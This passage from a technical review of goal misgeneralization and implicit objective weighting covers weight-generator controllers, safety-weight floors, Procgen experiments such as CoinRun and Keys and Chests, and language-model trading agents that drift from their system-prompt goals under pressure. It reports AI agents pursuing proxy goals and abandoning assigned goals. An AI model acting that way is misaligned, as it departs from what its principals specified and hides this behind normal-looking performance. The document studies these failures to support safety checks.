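where V is the best achievable value and ε is the largest distance, over all states, between the best policy's action probabilities and the nearest mixture of the controller's. Their γ is 0.99, so the first factor is 99. If the best policy and the controller each pick a single action in every state, ε is 0 when some weighting always yields the best action, and 2 when even one state lacks such a weighting. In the second case the bound is 198 times V, although the loss can never exceed V itself. The repertoire may well be to blame, but the bound can't show that. The training method is another suspect, since it assumes that small changes in the weights have smooth effects, whereas the controller's choice of action jumps from one to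 another.

### Energy as a priority when no battery remains

In the harder game, the generator sometimes put nearly all the weight on energy even though every battery was gone. Liu and colleagues trace this to a gap in the controller's training. Once no battery is left, each step only loses energy reward, so under energy-heavy weights the controller tends to collect the batteries and then end the episode by asking for help. As a result, it was rarely trained in states with low energy and no battery, and its estimates there don't reliably favour asking for help. The generator learned that an energy-heavy weighting in those states kept the agent going for longer, but someone reading the log would suppose that the agent was looking for a battery.

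The generator had trained on these states, but their combination with the weights was unfamiliar to the controller. A coverage check should therefore count pairs of states and weights, since a log of states alone would show nothing unusual. For the same reason, a weight reliably indicates a priority only where the controller has learned how to use it.

The simpler game shows how much switching between weights can change behaviour. The controller asked for help in essentially every episode under each of the fixed weightings, but in only 64% of episodes when a separate network, the generator, could vary the weights. In the other 36%, the agent ran out of energy, which is the only other way that game can end.

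The survival reward permits this because it is zero whether the agent asks for help or runs flat. The controller's own rewards include a 10-point penalty for running flat, but the generator never receives them. This is a gap in the objective, like the missing battery term in the delivery robot's reward, and more training increases its effects. The policy trained directly on survival in the simpler game asked for help in only 3% of episodes. Liu and colleagues also count the generator's fruit collection as a benefit, but nothing in the survival reward favours collecting fruit, and the amount collected fell during training before levelling off.

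None of these experiments measures how the weights drift in unfamiliar states. Liu and colleagues name such drift as a risk, recommend monitoring for it, and say they have not demonstrated safe operation under arbitrary distribution shifts. Their test games follow the same layout rules as the training games. Their warning therefore rests on how the generator works, and a small example shows why the warning is a good one.

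### An input that was always zero

Suppose a delivery robot's generator weighs energy against safety, and one of its inputs is a rain sensor. The robot was trained in dry weather, so the sensor always read zero. A learning algorithm updates each input's coefficient in proportion to the input's value, so the rain sensor's coefficient keeps its random initial value unless the algorithm also shrinks all coefficients during training.

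Like the generator of Liu and colleagues, this one ends with a softmax, which turns a raw score for each aim, called a logit, into weights that add up to 1. With two aims, the weight on safety is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(energy logit − safety logit)).

In a familiar state the two logits are equal, so the safety weight w is 0.5. If the rain sensor has a leftover coefficient of −0.4 in the safety logit and reads 10, that logit falls by 4 and w drops to 0.018.

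Now let the robot choose between two actions. Action A scores 1 for energy and 0 for safety, and action B scores 0.2 for energy and 1 for safety.

| Situation | Weight on safety | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Sensor reads 10 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.21 | A |
| Sensor reads 10, with a minimum of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.44 | A |
| Sensor reads 10, with a minimum of 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 | B |

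No component has broken, and the robot would have performed the same in training with a coefficient of zero or +0.4. The sign of the leftover value depends on chance, so another copy of the generator with a different random seed might become more cautious in the rain. Comparing several copies, as D'Amour and colleagues did with image classifiers, would reveal the disagreement if someone set the rain sensor above zero.

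A real generator has several layers, but the coefficients on a silent input still never change in the first layer. In the network that Liu and colleagues use, each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. If one input keeps growing, the units eventually stop switching on and off, and each logit then changes linearly with that input. Unless the largest logits have the same slope, the softmax eventually gives almost all the weight to one aim. An extreme reading therefore tends to concentrate the weight on one aim rather than spread it across several.

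Inputs that are constant but not zero cause a related problem. In Liu and colleagues' simpler game, the generator's inputs include the numbers of fruit trees and battery boxes, and there is always one of each. Training can determine the combined effect of such an input and the constant term in each unit, but not how much each contributes, just as the van's training fixed only the sum of two weights. How the effect is divided would matter in a game with three battery boxes.

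This fault is easy to look for. An engineer can list the inputs that never varied in training, set each to values it could take in service, and record the weights and the resulting action. If an input was always zero, setting its first-layer coefficients to zero removes its effect on the weights without changing the output in any training state. The generator then ignores rain, which may also be wrong but is predictable. Inputs that varied only together need to be tested in pairs, because varying one at a time would miss a combination such as a low battery in a dense crowd.

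### Why a minimum weight may not be enough

Liu and colleagues propose a floor under the weight on safety, which the generator can't go below. The floor, η(s), may depend on the state. In the rain example, a floor of 0.3 raises the weight on safety more than sixteenfold and still leaves the robot choosing A. B wins only if

w > E / (E + S),

where E is the energy score the robot gives up by choosing B and S is the safety score it gains. Here that is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.444. The floor is also slow to take effect. The choice flips to A when the sensor reads about 0.56, but the weight doesn't reach 0.3 until the reading is about 2.1. Between those readings the robot takes the less safe action while its weight on safety is still above the minimum.

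The required floor differs from state to state. If B were only 0.1 safer than A, the weight on safety would have to exceed 0.889. A single floor high enough for every state could leave the robot unable to do its job. A state-dependent floor η(s) seems a natural alternative, but someone has to write or learn it, and it has to be right in the unfamiliar states where the generator can't be trusted. The calculation also assumes that the controller's scores for A and B are correct. If the controller has no experience of rain and wrongly scores A as safer, it will select A even with a weight of 1 on safety.

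A floor also works only if putting more weight on an aim yields more of it. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that this fails for some aims. They ran weight-conditioned agents in three video games under 30 evenly spaced weightings and calculated the rank correlation between each aim's weight and the reward the agent earned for it. A correlation of 1 means that the reward always rises with the weight. In Tetris, the correlations ranged from 0.695 to 0.874. In Snake, the correlation was 0.959 for the reward term concerning death but −0.655 for the one concerning corpses. Raising the weight on corpses generally lowered the reward for that term, so a minimum weight there would do harm. In a battle-arena game, the correlation for towers was 0.056, so a minimum weight on towers would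 have almost no effect.

Common performance measures can miss this. Hypervolume, for example, measures how much of the space of possible scores an agent's results cover. In the battle-arena game, an ordinary agent with no weight input had a hypervolume of 1.33, while the weight-conditioned agent had 0.37. An assessor should therefore ask for the correlation for each aim that has a floor, calculated in states like those where the floor is supposed to help. A high correlation is not enough on its own, because it shows the direction of the effect but not whether the weight is large enough to change a particular action. A change in weights may also take time to have an effect. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, the agent took a little while to respond because its network carries a memory of earlier steps.

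Liu and colleagues' controller responds gradually to the weight on safety. With all the weight on energy, it spent an average of 0.77 steps per episode in the danger zone. Moving 0.2 of the weight to safety reduced this to 0.66, and moving 0.4 reduced it to 0.52, partly because the episodes were shorter. A constant safety weight of 0.3 would probably produce an average between those two. With all the weight on safety, the average was still 0.24, although an episode can begin with the agent already in the zone.

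### Acceptable ranges, vetted skills and a broader objective

Liu and colleagues recommend other safeguards but test none of them. Some apply during operation, such as alarms based on how the weights change over time. Others apply before deployment and restrict the weights the generator may choose, the behaviour it can call on, or the goal it trains for.

An acceptable range sets both upper and lower limits on the weights. DoorDash's dispatch system has a simple version, with fixed limits on its multiplier for fast delivery. A stricter version allows only combinations of weights that engineers have already tried. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* (Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz, 2024) applies this to a full-scale autonomous car that follows a racing line. The car's controller repeatedly plans a short stretch of driving that minimises a weighted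 combination of jerk, fast steering and errors in position, heading and speed. A learned agent picks one of 26 sets of weights based on the road ahead. Some sets suit straights, some suit bends and a few suit both.

An optimisation program compiled the catalogue by testing candidate sets of weights on training tracks. It rejected any that broke the controller's limits on acceleration or let the car stray too far from the line. The car drove well even when an untrained agent chose among the remaining sets. Zarrouki and colleagues conclude that restricting the agent to the catalogue guarantees safety, whereas letting it choose any weights does not.

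That guarantee covers only the conditions tested. The program held each set of weights constant on particular tracks, so the tests do not cover an icy road or every possible sequence of switches. Control engineers have long known that switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. The grid-world agent that stopped calling for help is a milder case of the same problem, since any catalogue of its fixed weightings would have passed a test for calling for help. A catalogue does make the remaining work finite. With 26 sets, there are 650 possible switches from one to another, few enough to simulate each in a range of states.

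Restricting the controller's repertoire addresses a different risk, which is that the generator may learn to select whichever weightings produce a harmful action when that action helps survival. Liu and colleagues prove that if the controller takes the same action in a state under every weighting, the combined system takes it too, whether the action is good or bad. They suggest validating all of the controller's policies before training the generator, excluding prohibited behaviour, and blocking certain actions in certain states. Blocking is the most dependable of these because it works whatever the weights are, but it needs a reliable way to recognise those states. Validation should include weightings that look pointless in a given state, such as putting energy first when no battery is left, because a generator may find a use for them.

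Designers can also keep an essential requirement out of the generator's reach. *PCHC* (2026), which presents a controller for humanoid robots, leaves the reward for the basic task outside the adjustable weights, so that no setting can reduce it to zero. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) takes a similar approach to a heavy-duty hybrid powertrain, whose battery must finish each trip within a set range of charge. In a representative training run, the policy met this requirement under all 32 weightings tested, on six driving cycles, some of them from outside the training pool. Testing a grid of weightings in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions is a good model for checking any weight-conditioned controller. The same paper proves that a policy may meet the requirement when it chooses actions partly at random,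 as in training, but violate it when it always takes its preferred action. The test should therefore run the policy in the mode that the deployed system will use.

Finally, Liu and colleagues propose training the generator on more than survival, with separate goals for the task, safety and people. In the grid world, even a small reward for asking for help instead of running out of charge would have trained the generator toward the ending its designers preferred. But a broader objective also needs a way to settle trade-offs between its parts. If the designers add the parts up, they are again choosing fixed weights, one level higher, and the undecided-direction check applies there. With one column each for the task, safety and people, the check can show whether the generator's training ever forced a choice between them.

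## Predicting which goal a trained policy carries into new states

A policy without a weight generator has no weights to log, because its weighting is implicit in its network's parameters, which often number in the millions. An engineer therefore has to predict which of the goals that fit the training will guide the policy in an unfamiliar state. Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a learner simple enough to inspect. An assistant watches Alice book two flights, then searches for weights on cost, stops and night travel that reproduce her choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. Both times she picks a non-stop night flight over options with a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce both choices, and which set the assistant finds depends on how it searches. If it finds the second set, it will book expensive night flights,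 because it counts cost and night travel as benefits.

Training a neural network also involves selecting among solutions that fit the data equally well. *Inductive bias* is the tendency of an architecture and a learning algorithm to favour some of these solutions over others. Shah and colleagues concede that the idea of goal misgeneralization is not enough to predict which goal will result. Such a prediction requires evidence about inductive biases, which so far comes mostly from mazes and simple video games.

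### Conditions for a proxy to win

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work outside it. An agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail in a new level without pursuing any goal. Second, some proxy goal must correlate with the intended reward in training but not in the new setting. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions. More varied training levels may even make the problem worse, since they make the agent more capable, and the proxy will still correlate with the reward unless some of those levels separate the two.

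Friedl and colleagues prove a general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce goal misgeneralization. In their example, a system trained on labels that are always correct may learn to give either the correct label or the label its human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on cases the engineer would get wrong.

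Even when both conditions hold, the policy may not learn the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect it to do so when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal. They suggest that the proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or on features that the network's inductive bias favours. It may also be *denser*, meaning that the agent can make progress on it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. They cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

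*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a different rule of thumb, that the more consistently a goal correlates with reward, the more likely policies are to learn it. If the reward is correct, this rule favours the intended goal, because no proxy can correlate with the reward better than the goal it stands for. The experiments below suggest that policies can learn a goal that is easier to learn even when another goal correlates somewhat more consistently with reward.

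### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. They modified games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, and trained agents to play from the screen image alone. They trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, except where they varied the set-up.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training is always against the wall at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin after training, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this less often when some of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

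The score alone would not have revealed this, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. An assessor therefore needs to know what a system would score if it ignored the intended goal.

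The second game is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and in tests the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner. This made the corner an imperfect proxy for the cheese's location, but the mouse kept going there until the region was quite large.

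In another version of the maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere. It then faced a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. The training reward fits both finding lines and finding yellow objects, so this result is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines but intended behavior if they wanted yellow objects.

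### Keys, chests and an implied weighting

The fourth experiment comes closest to a trade-off between aims. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys an agent picked up largely determined how many chests it could open. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

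An observer who fitted weights to the agent's behaviour in training would have found a high weight on keys and seen no problem with it, because it earned a high reward there. The agent kept the same weighting at test, but the ratio of keys to chests changed, which made the weight on keys too high. Keys also fit the prediction about density, since an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

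*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a similar symptom with a different cause. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on a reward model that had learned to score promising situations highly climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The reward model overvalued an intermediate step, so the agent's behaviour matched its reward. In Keys and Chests, the agent overvalued the intermediate step even though the reward was correct. The first check described earlier, computing each agent's score on its own training reward, would distinguish the two cases.

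### Two networks, two proxies

The agents in these experiments learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that trains an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which predicts future reward. The actor learns from the critic's predictions, so the critic might seem to indicate the actor's goal.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent trained in CoinRun shared its critic's goal. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that shared the critic's goal would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

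The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Both goals are proxies for reaching the coin, and in training they lead to the same actions. A sensible-looking critic is therefore weak evidence about the policy. Langosco and colleagues note that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true one.

### Does the agent prefer colour to shape?

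*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a narrower explanation for the yellow gem result than the apparent one, that these networks generalize by colour. The finding is based on more than 1,000 trained agents. The original test was flawed because the game shrinks its picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and the colours were pure.

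Most of 100 agents that differed only in the random seed of their training run still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. The agent can find a yellow line using either grid or both, and it earns the same reward either way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green grid went for the green line, while those relying on the red grid went for the gem. An agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so this explanation covers a good part, but not all, of what looked like a general preference for colour.

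The relevant features are therefore those in the system's actual inputs, which may not be the ones its designers would name. For example, a delivery robot that scans with a laser at ankle height might detect a "person" as a pair of moving curves of a certain width. An engineer listing candidate goals should also describe them in terms of these input features.

### One policy with more than one goal

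A policy may also have learned both the intended goal and a proxy. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a cheese-seeking agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five region. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. The policy took the cheese in 71.4% of them.

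Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice between the cheese and the corner with 82.4% accuracy from three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the measurements eliminated nearly two fifths of the errors. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close by on the screen.

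Here the objective shifts within a single frozen policy. The policy's behaviour implies a weighting between cheese and corner that varies with the distance to the cheese. A weight generator's output also varies with the state, but this policy has no component that outputs the weights. An engineer can still estimate how the weighting depends on distance by recording the policy's choices at many forks and fitting a model to them, as Mini and colleagues did.

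They also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single value out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to a chosen spot, but control was partial and worked less well away from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any edit, so the network probably contains other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers did not find.

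### Shifts that a system brings about itself

Langosco and colleagues changed the game between training and testing, but Shah and colleagues add cases where the game stays the same. In their monster world, described earlier, the agent reached the unfamiliar state only because the test ran longer than training. There it gathered too many shields but didn't ignore apples, so its behaviour lay between the two goals that fitted its training. A longer mission is therefore itself a change of distribution, even with the same robot on the same streets.

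In a second case, an agent learns continuously, with no resets and no separate test phase. It earns a point for each tree it chops on a ten-by-ten grid. The chance that a new tree appears at each step depends on how many are left. With nine trees standing it is about 29%, with one it is about 9%, and with none it is one in a million. The best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. While the agent was clumsy, it could not do much damage, so every improvement in chopping increased its reward, and "chop as fast as possible" fitted its experience as well as "chop sustainably". Once it became competent, it cleared almost every tree in most copies of the world, then went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to chop less. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never grew back, so the agent could not learn from its mistake.

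A system that learns in operation can correct a wrong goal, but the tree world shows that this makes it safer only if the wrong goal does no permanent damage first. In that example, the system's own growing skill produced the unfamiliar state, and a test run before its skill grew would have found nothing wrong.

The third case involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had none, it often asked a pointless question, such as what the value of 6 was, before giving the answer. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least once", and the model followed the second even though its instructions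 described the first.

In each case, training held something constant, whether the presence of monsters, the agent's own clumsiness or the number of unknowns. Shah and colleagues point out that training always holds countless features constant, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learns before the pandemic to book Alice's meetings in restaurants and continues to do so after she starts to prefer video calls.

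### Preferences after one or two rounds of training

These demonstrations show that training can produce a wrong goal, but each uses a single training set-up that its designers picked. Jason Brown and Edward Young varied the set-up systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They asked whether an agent's training history alone is enough to predict its choices in new situations.

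Brown and Young's agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes with randomly placed walls. Each training maze contained one goal object, which could be black, red or blue and shaped as a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching it earned 1 point, every other step subtracted 0.1, and the episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not found it. A training *pipeline* had one or two stages of 3 million steps, each with its own fixed goal. For example, an agent might learn to find blue diamonds and then red crosses. Twelve agents had one stage and 96 had two. Brown and Young later trained 190 more with a distractor, a second object worth no points, for a total of 298.

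The researchers then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects. Adding the colour green and two new shapes made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither.

They first checked whether the choices made sense together. Suppose that each object has a score and that the probability of choosing A over B is

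1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

An agent that chooses A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, must then choose A over C nine times in ten. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding pairs in which the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, they were right for 89.73%, where guessing would give 50%. The reward did not require this consistency, because no training maze offered a choice between two objects that both earned reward.

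Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was an agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

Goals from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward for the last 3 million steps. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and left the new one weak. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red highly but crosses far less than an agent trained on red crosses alone did. Psychologists call a similar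 effect in animals *blocking*. If a bell already predicts food, the animal learns little about a light that appears alongside the bell.

Blocking made the order of training matter when the goals shared a feature, since crosses often counted for much less when they came second. Order showed no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common. Agents trained on a wider range of features went after more of the test objects.

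### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called *latent policy gradients*. Instead of simulating the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network, it simulates ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. These are the *latent variables*, written as a vector w. A vector φ lists an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. A matrix S, the *saliency matrix*, sets how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. The value of an object is

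v = φ · Sw.

If the object is alone in a maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). Training raises p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half. The constant τ therefore sets how far the simulated agent falls short of perfect reliability. The gradient with respect to w is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

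The first two factors are ordinary numbers, so without a distractor every update moves w along the same direction, Sᵀφ. The updates stop when v reaches 1/τ. If a stage starts from w₀ and runs to completion, it ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Geometrically, this is a projection. It gives the smallest change to w that brings the goal's value to 1/τ.

Suppose there are only two features, shape and colour, and S is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so that shape is more salient. The goal has both features, so φ = (1, 1). Training starts from zero, and 1/τ = 5. Then Sᵀφ = (2, 1), and its squared length is 4 + 1 = 5. The fraction in brackets is 5/5 = 1, so w = (2, 1) and Sw = (4, 1). The goal has a value of 4 + 1 = 5, as required. An object that shares only the goal's shape has a value of 4, and one that shares only its colour has a value of 1.

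When a maze contains both objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second and neither are in the ratio exp(4) : exp(1) : 1, or about 54.6 : 2.7 : 1. The agent reaches the object with the right shape in 94% of all episodes, and in 95% of those in which it reaches either object. Shape is twice as salient but has four times the value, because S is applied both when training changes w and when w determines the value.

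The value of 5 for 1/τ is only illustrative. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which makes 1/τ about 1.43. The values would then be 1.15 and 0.29, and the agent would follow shape in about 70% of the episodes in which it reached either object. With the same saliency matrix, a more reliable agent shows a stronger preference.

The formula also reproduces persistence and blocking. Let the features be red, diamond and cross, with saliencies of 1, 2 and 2, and keep 1/τ at 5. Training on a red diamond gives red a value of 1 and diamond a value of 4. If a second stage then trains the agent on red crosses, the new goal starts with a value of 1 because it is red. Only 4 more points are needed, and the formula divides them between red and cross in the ratio 1 to 4:

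| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

In the third row, the agent has just finished training on red crosses. If it meets a cross and a diamond, both in a neutral colour, it will choose the diamond in 69% of the episodes in which it reaches either. This preference cannot be predicted from its training score, because a red cross has the full value of 5.

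The fitted saliency matrix S accounts for the exception to the rule about shape. The entries of SSᵀ measure how strongly training on one feature raises the value of another, and the diagonal entries measure each feature's effect on itself. These diagonal entries are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, so colour outweighs shape for a red diamond but not for a red cross.

### How well the predictions hold up

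Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 constants to all 298 agents. They measured the error as the average divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, and compared several versions of the model:

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Both training stages, in order | 0.151 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| The last stage only | 0.204 |
| No information (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 |
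| A value for each feature, fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

The last row uses the behaviour that the other rows predict, so it marks the best result that any model that adds up feature values can achieve. The full model achieves about 89% of the possible improvement over having no information. In 79% of clear cases, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often, compared with 72% for the version that uses only information about the last stage. The error rose only slightly, to 0.153, when the researchers tested the model on pipelines left out of the fitting.

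Knowing the earlier stage helps a good deal, but knowing the order adds little on average. An assessor should therefore ask for a system's full training history, including any stage whose goal the developers have since abandoned. When Brown and Young fitted the constants only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half the error with no information. This suggests that an engineer could measure saliencies in short single-stage runs before running the full pipeline.

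### Limits of the evidence

Brown and Young trained all their agents with PPO, using the same small convolutional architecture, in one kind of maze. Convolutional image classifiers are known to favour shape over colour, so the ranking of features may not apply to other architectures. It didn't even apply to the convolutional agents of Langosco and colleagues, which chose the yellow gem. An object's value may also not be a simple sum of its features, just as the rule "keep your distance unless the battery is low" depends on a product of two features.

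Each agent also had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar pipelines largely substitute for repeated runs, which is reasonable for averages but not for any particular agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the seed, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the agents that navigated well strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains and deploys a single policy could get such an exception, and no forecast based on the pipeline would reveal it.

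Whether the effects of early training persist may depend on the size of the network. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image classifiers first on random labels and then mostly on correct ones. Small networks ended up less accurate than if they had begun with the correct labels, but for sufficiently large networks the order made almost no difference. Language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters still showed the effect, probably because the larger models also trained on more data. The effect seems to depend on the network's size relative to its task. But Harwani and Zheng measured how well a network learns the later data, and a large network could learn a second goal perfectly while keeping the first.

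The goal an agent carries into new states may also depend on how much of its training it remembers. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that has to choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. It counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice and chooses in proportion to those counts. If 80 of its first 100 cases reward good conduct and it then moves to an environment that rewards only the task, it takes 60 more cases before it chooses the task half the time. If the early training had been ten times as long, it would take 600. An agent that remembers only its last 100 cases would reach the halfway point after about 38, however long the early training had been. Early training can thus preserve either a good trade-off or a bad one, though Brennan and colleagues warn that violations can become more common well before the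 halfway point. In the example, the agent's rate of choosing the task rises from 20% to 33% after only 20 new cases. In their experiments with small neural networks, both memory and the training target affected the outcome, but these results don't establish that deployed language models work the same way.

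## Checking language-model agents whose instructions conflict

A language-model agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by running code, sending email or trading shares. The model reads text and writes more, one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, and the software carries out any commands in the output. Like the maze agents, a language-model agent has only an implicit weighting.

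Training first shapes how a model weighs conflicting aims. The model learns to predict a large body of text, and developers then fine-tune it on examples and ratings of good conduct. Some developers also write a *specification*, a document that describes how the model should behave, and use it to produce the examples and ratings. A business that deploys the model adds a *system prompt*, a standing instruction at the start of the text. Everything the agent reads and does accumulates in its *context*, which the model processes again before each action. The parameters stay fixed after deployment, but the system prompt and context vary, so the same model can weigh the same two aims differently in different conversations.

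### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well agents keep to an assigned goal under pressure. Each agent managed a fictional investment firm's portfolio. Its system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the simulation pushed it towards a rival goal, such as profit. In each of 30 simulated quarters, the agent chose between stocks that suited one goal and stocks that suited the other. It received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of competitors doing better, but never a direct instruction to change its goal.

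*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. To measure it, the researchers recorded what share of its available budget each agent put into stocks that matched its goal, first without pressure and then with it. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. They counted any increase as zero before averaging over 20 runs, so random variation alone would produce a small positive score.

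With a system prompt that only stated the goal, all four models drifted. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was low emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A stronger prompt that told the agent the stated goal was its only one, and to ignore the other completely, nearly eliminated the drift. The short prompt didn't specify how much weight to give a worried stakeholder, so the scores partly measured how each model filled that gap. The stronger prompt had the largest relative effect on the more capable models, which fits this explanation.

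A harder test used the strong prompt throughout. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, even without hostile emails. In 240 runs, including some with a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested a smaller share in low-emission stocks than it did without pressure. Agents were worse at selling the shares left over from the profit phase than at buying the right new ones, although the prompt included an instruction to sell.

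To test why longer profit phases caused more drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores fell well below their original level, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. The researchers then restored the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. They suggest that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The random-string test is also hard to interpret because an agent that copies gibberish can't operate its trading tools. The measure counts a failure to invest as drift, so a capability failure and a change of goal can produce the same score.

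### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini and five newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran the Claude and Gemini models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their measure uses the portfolio at a single moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

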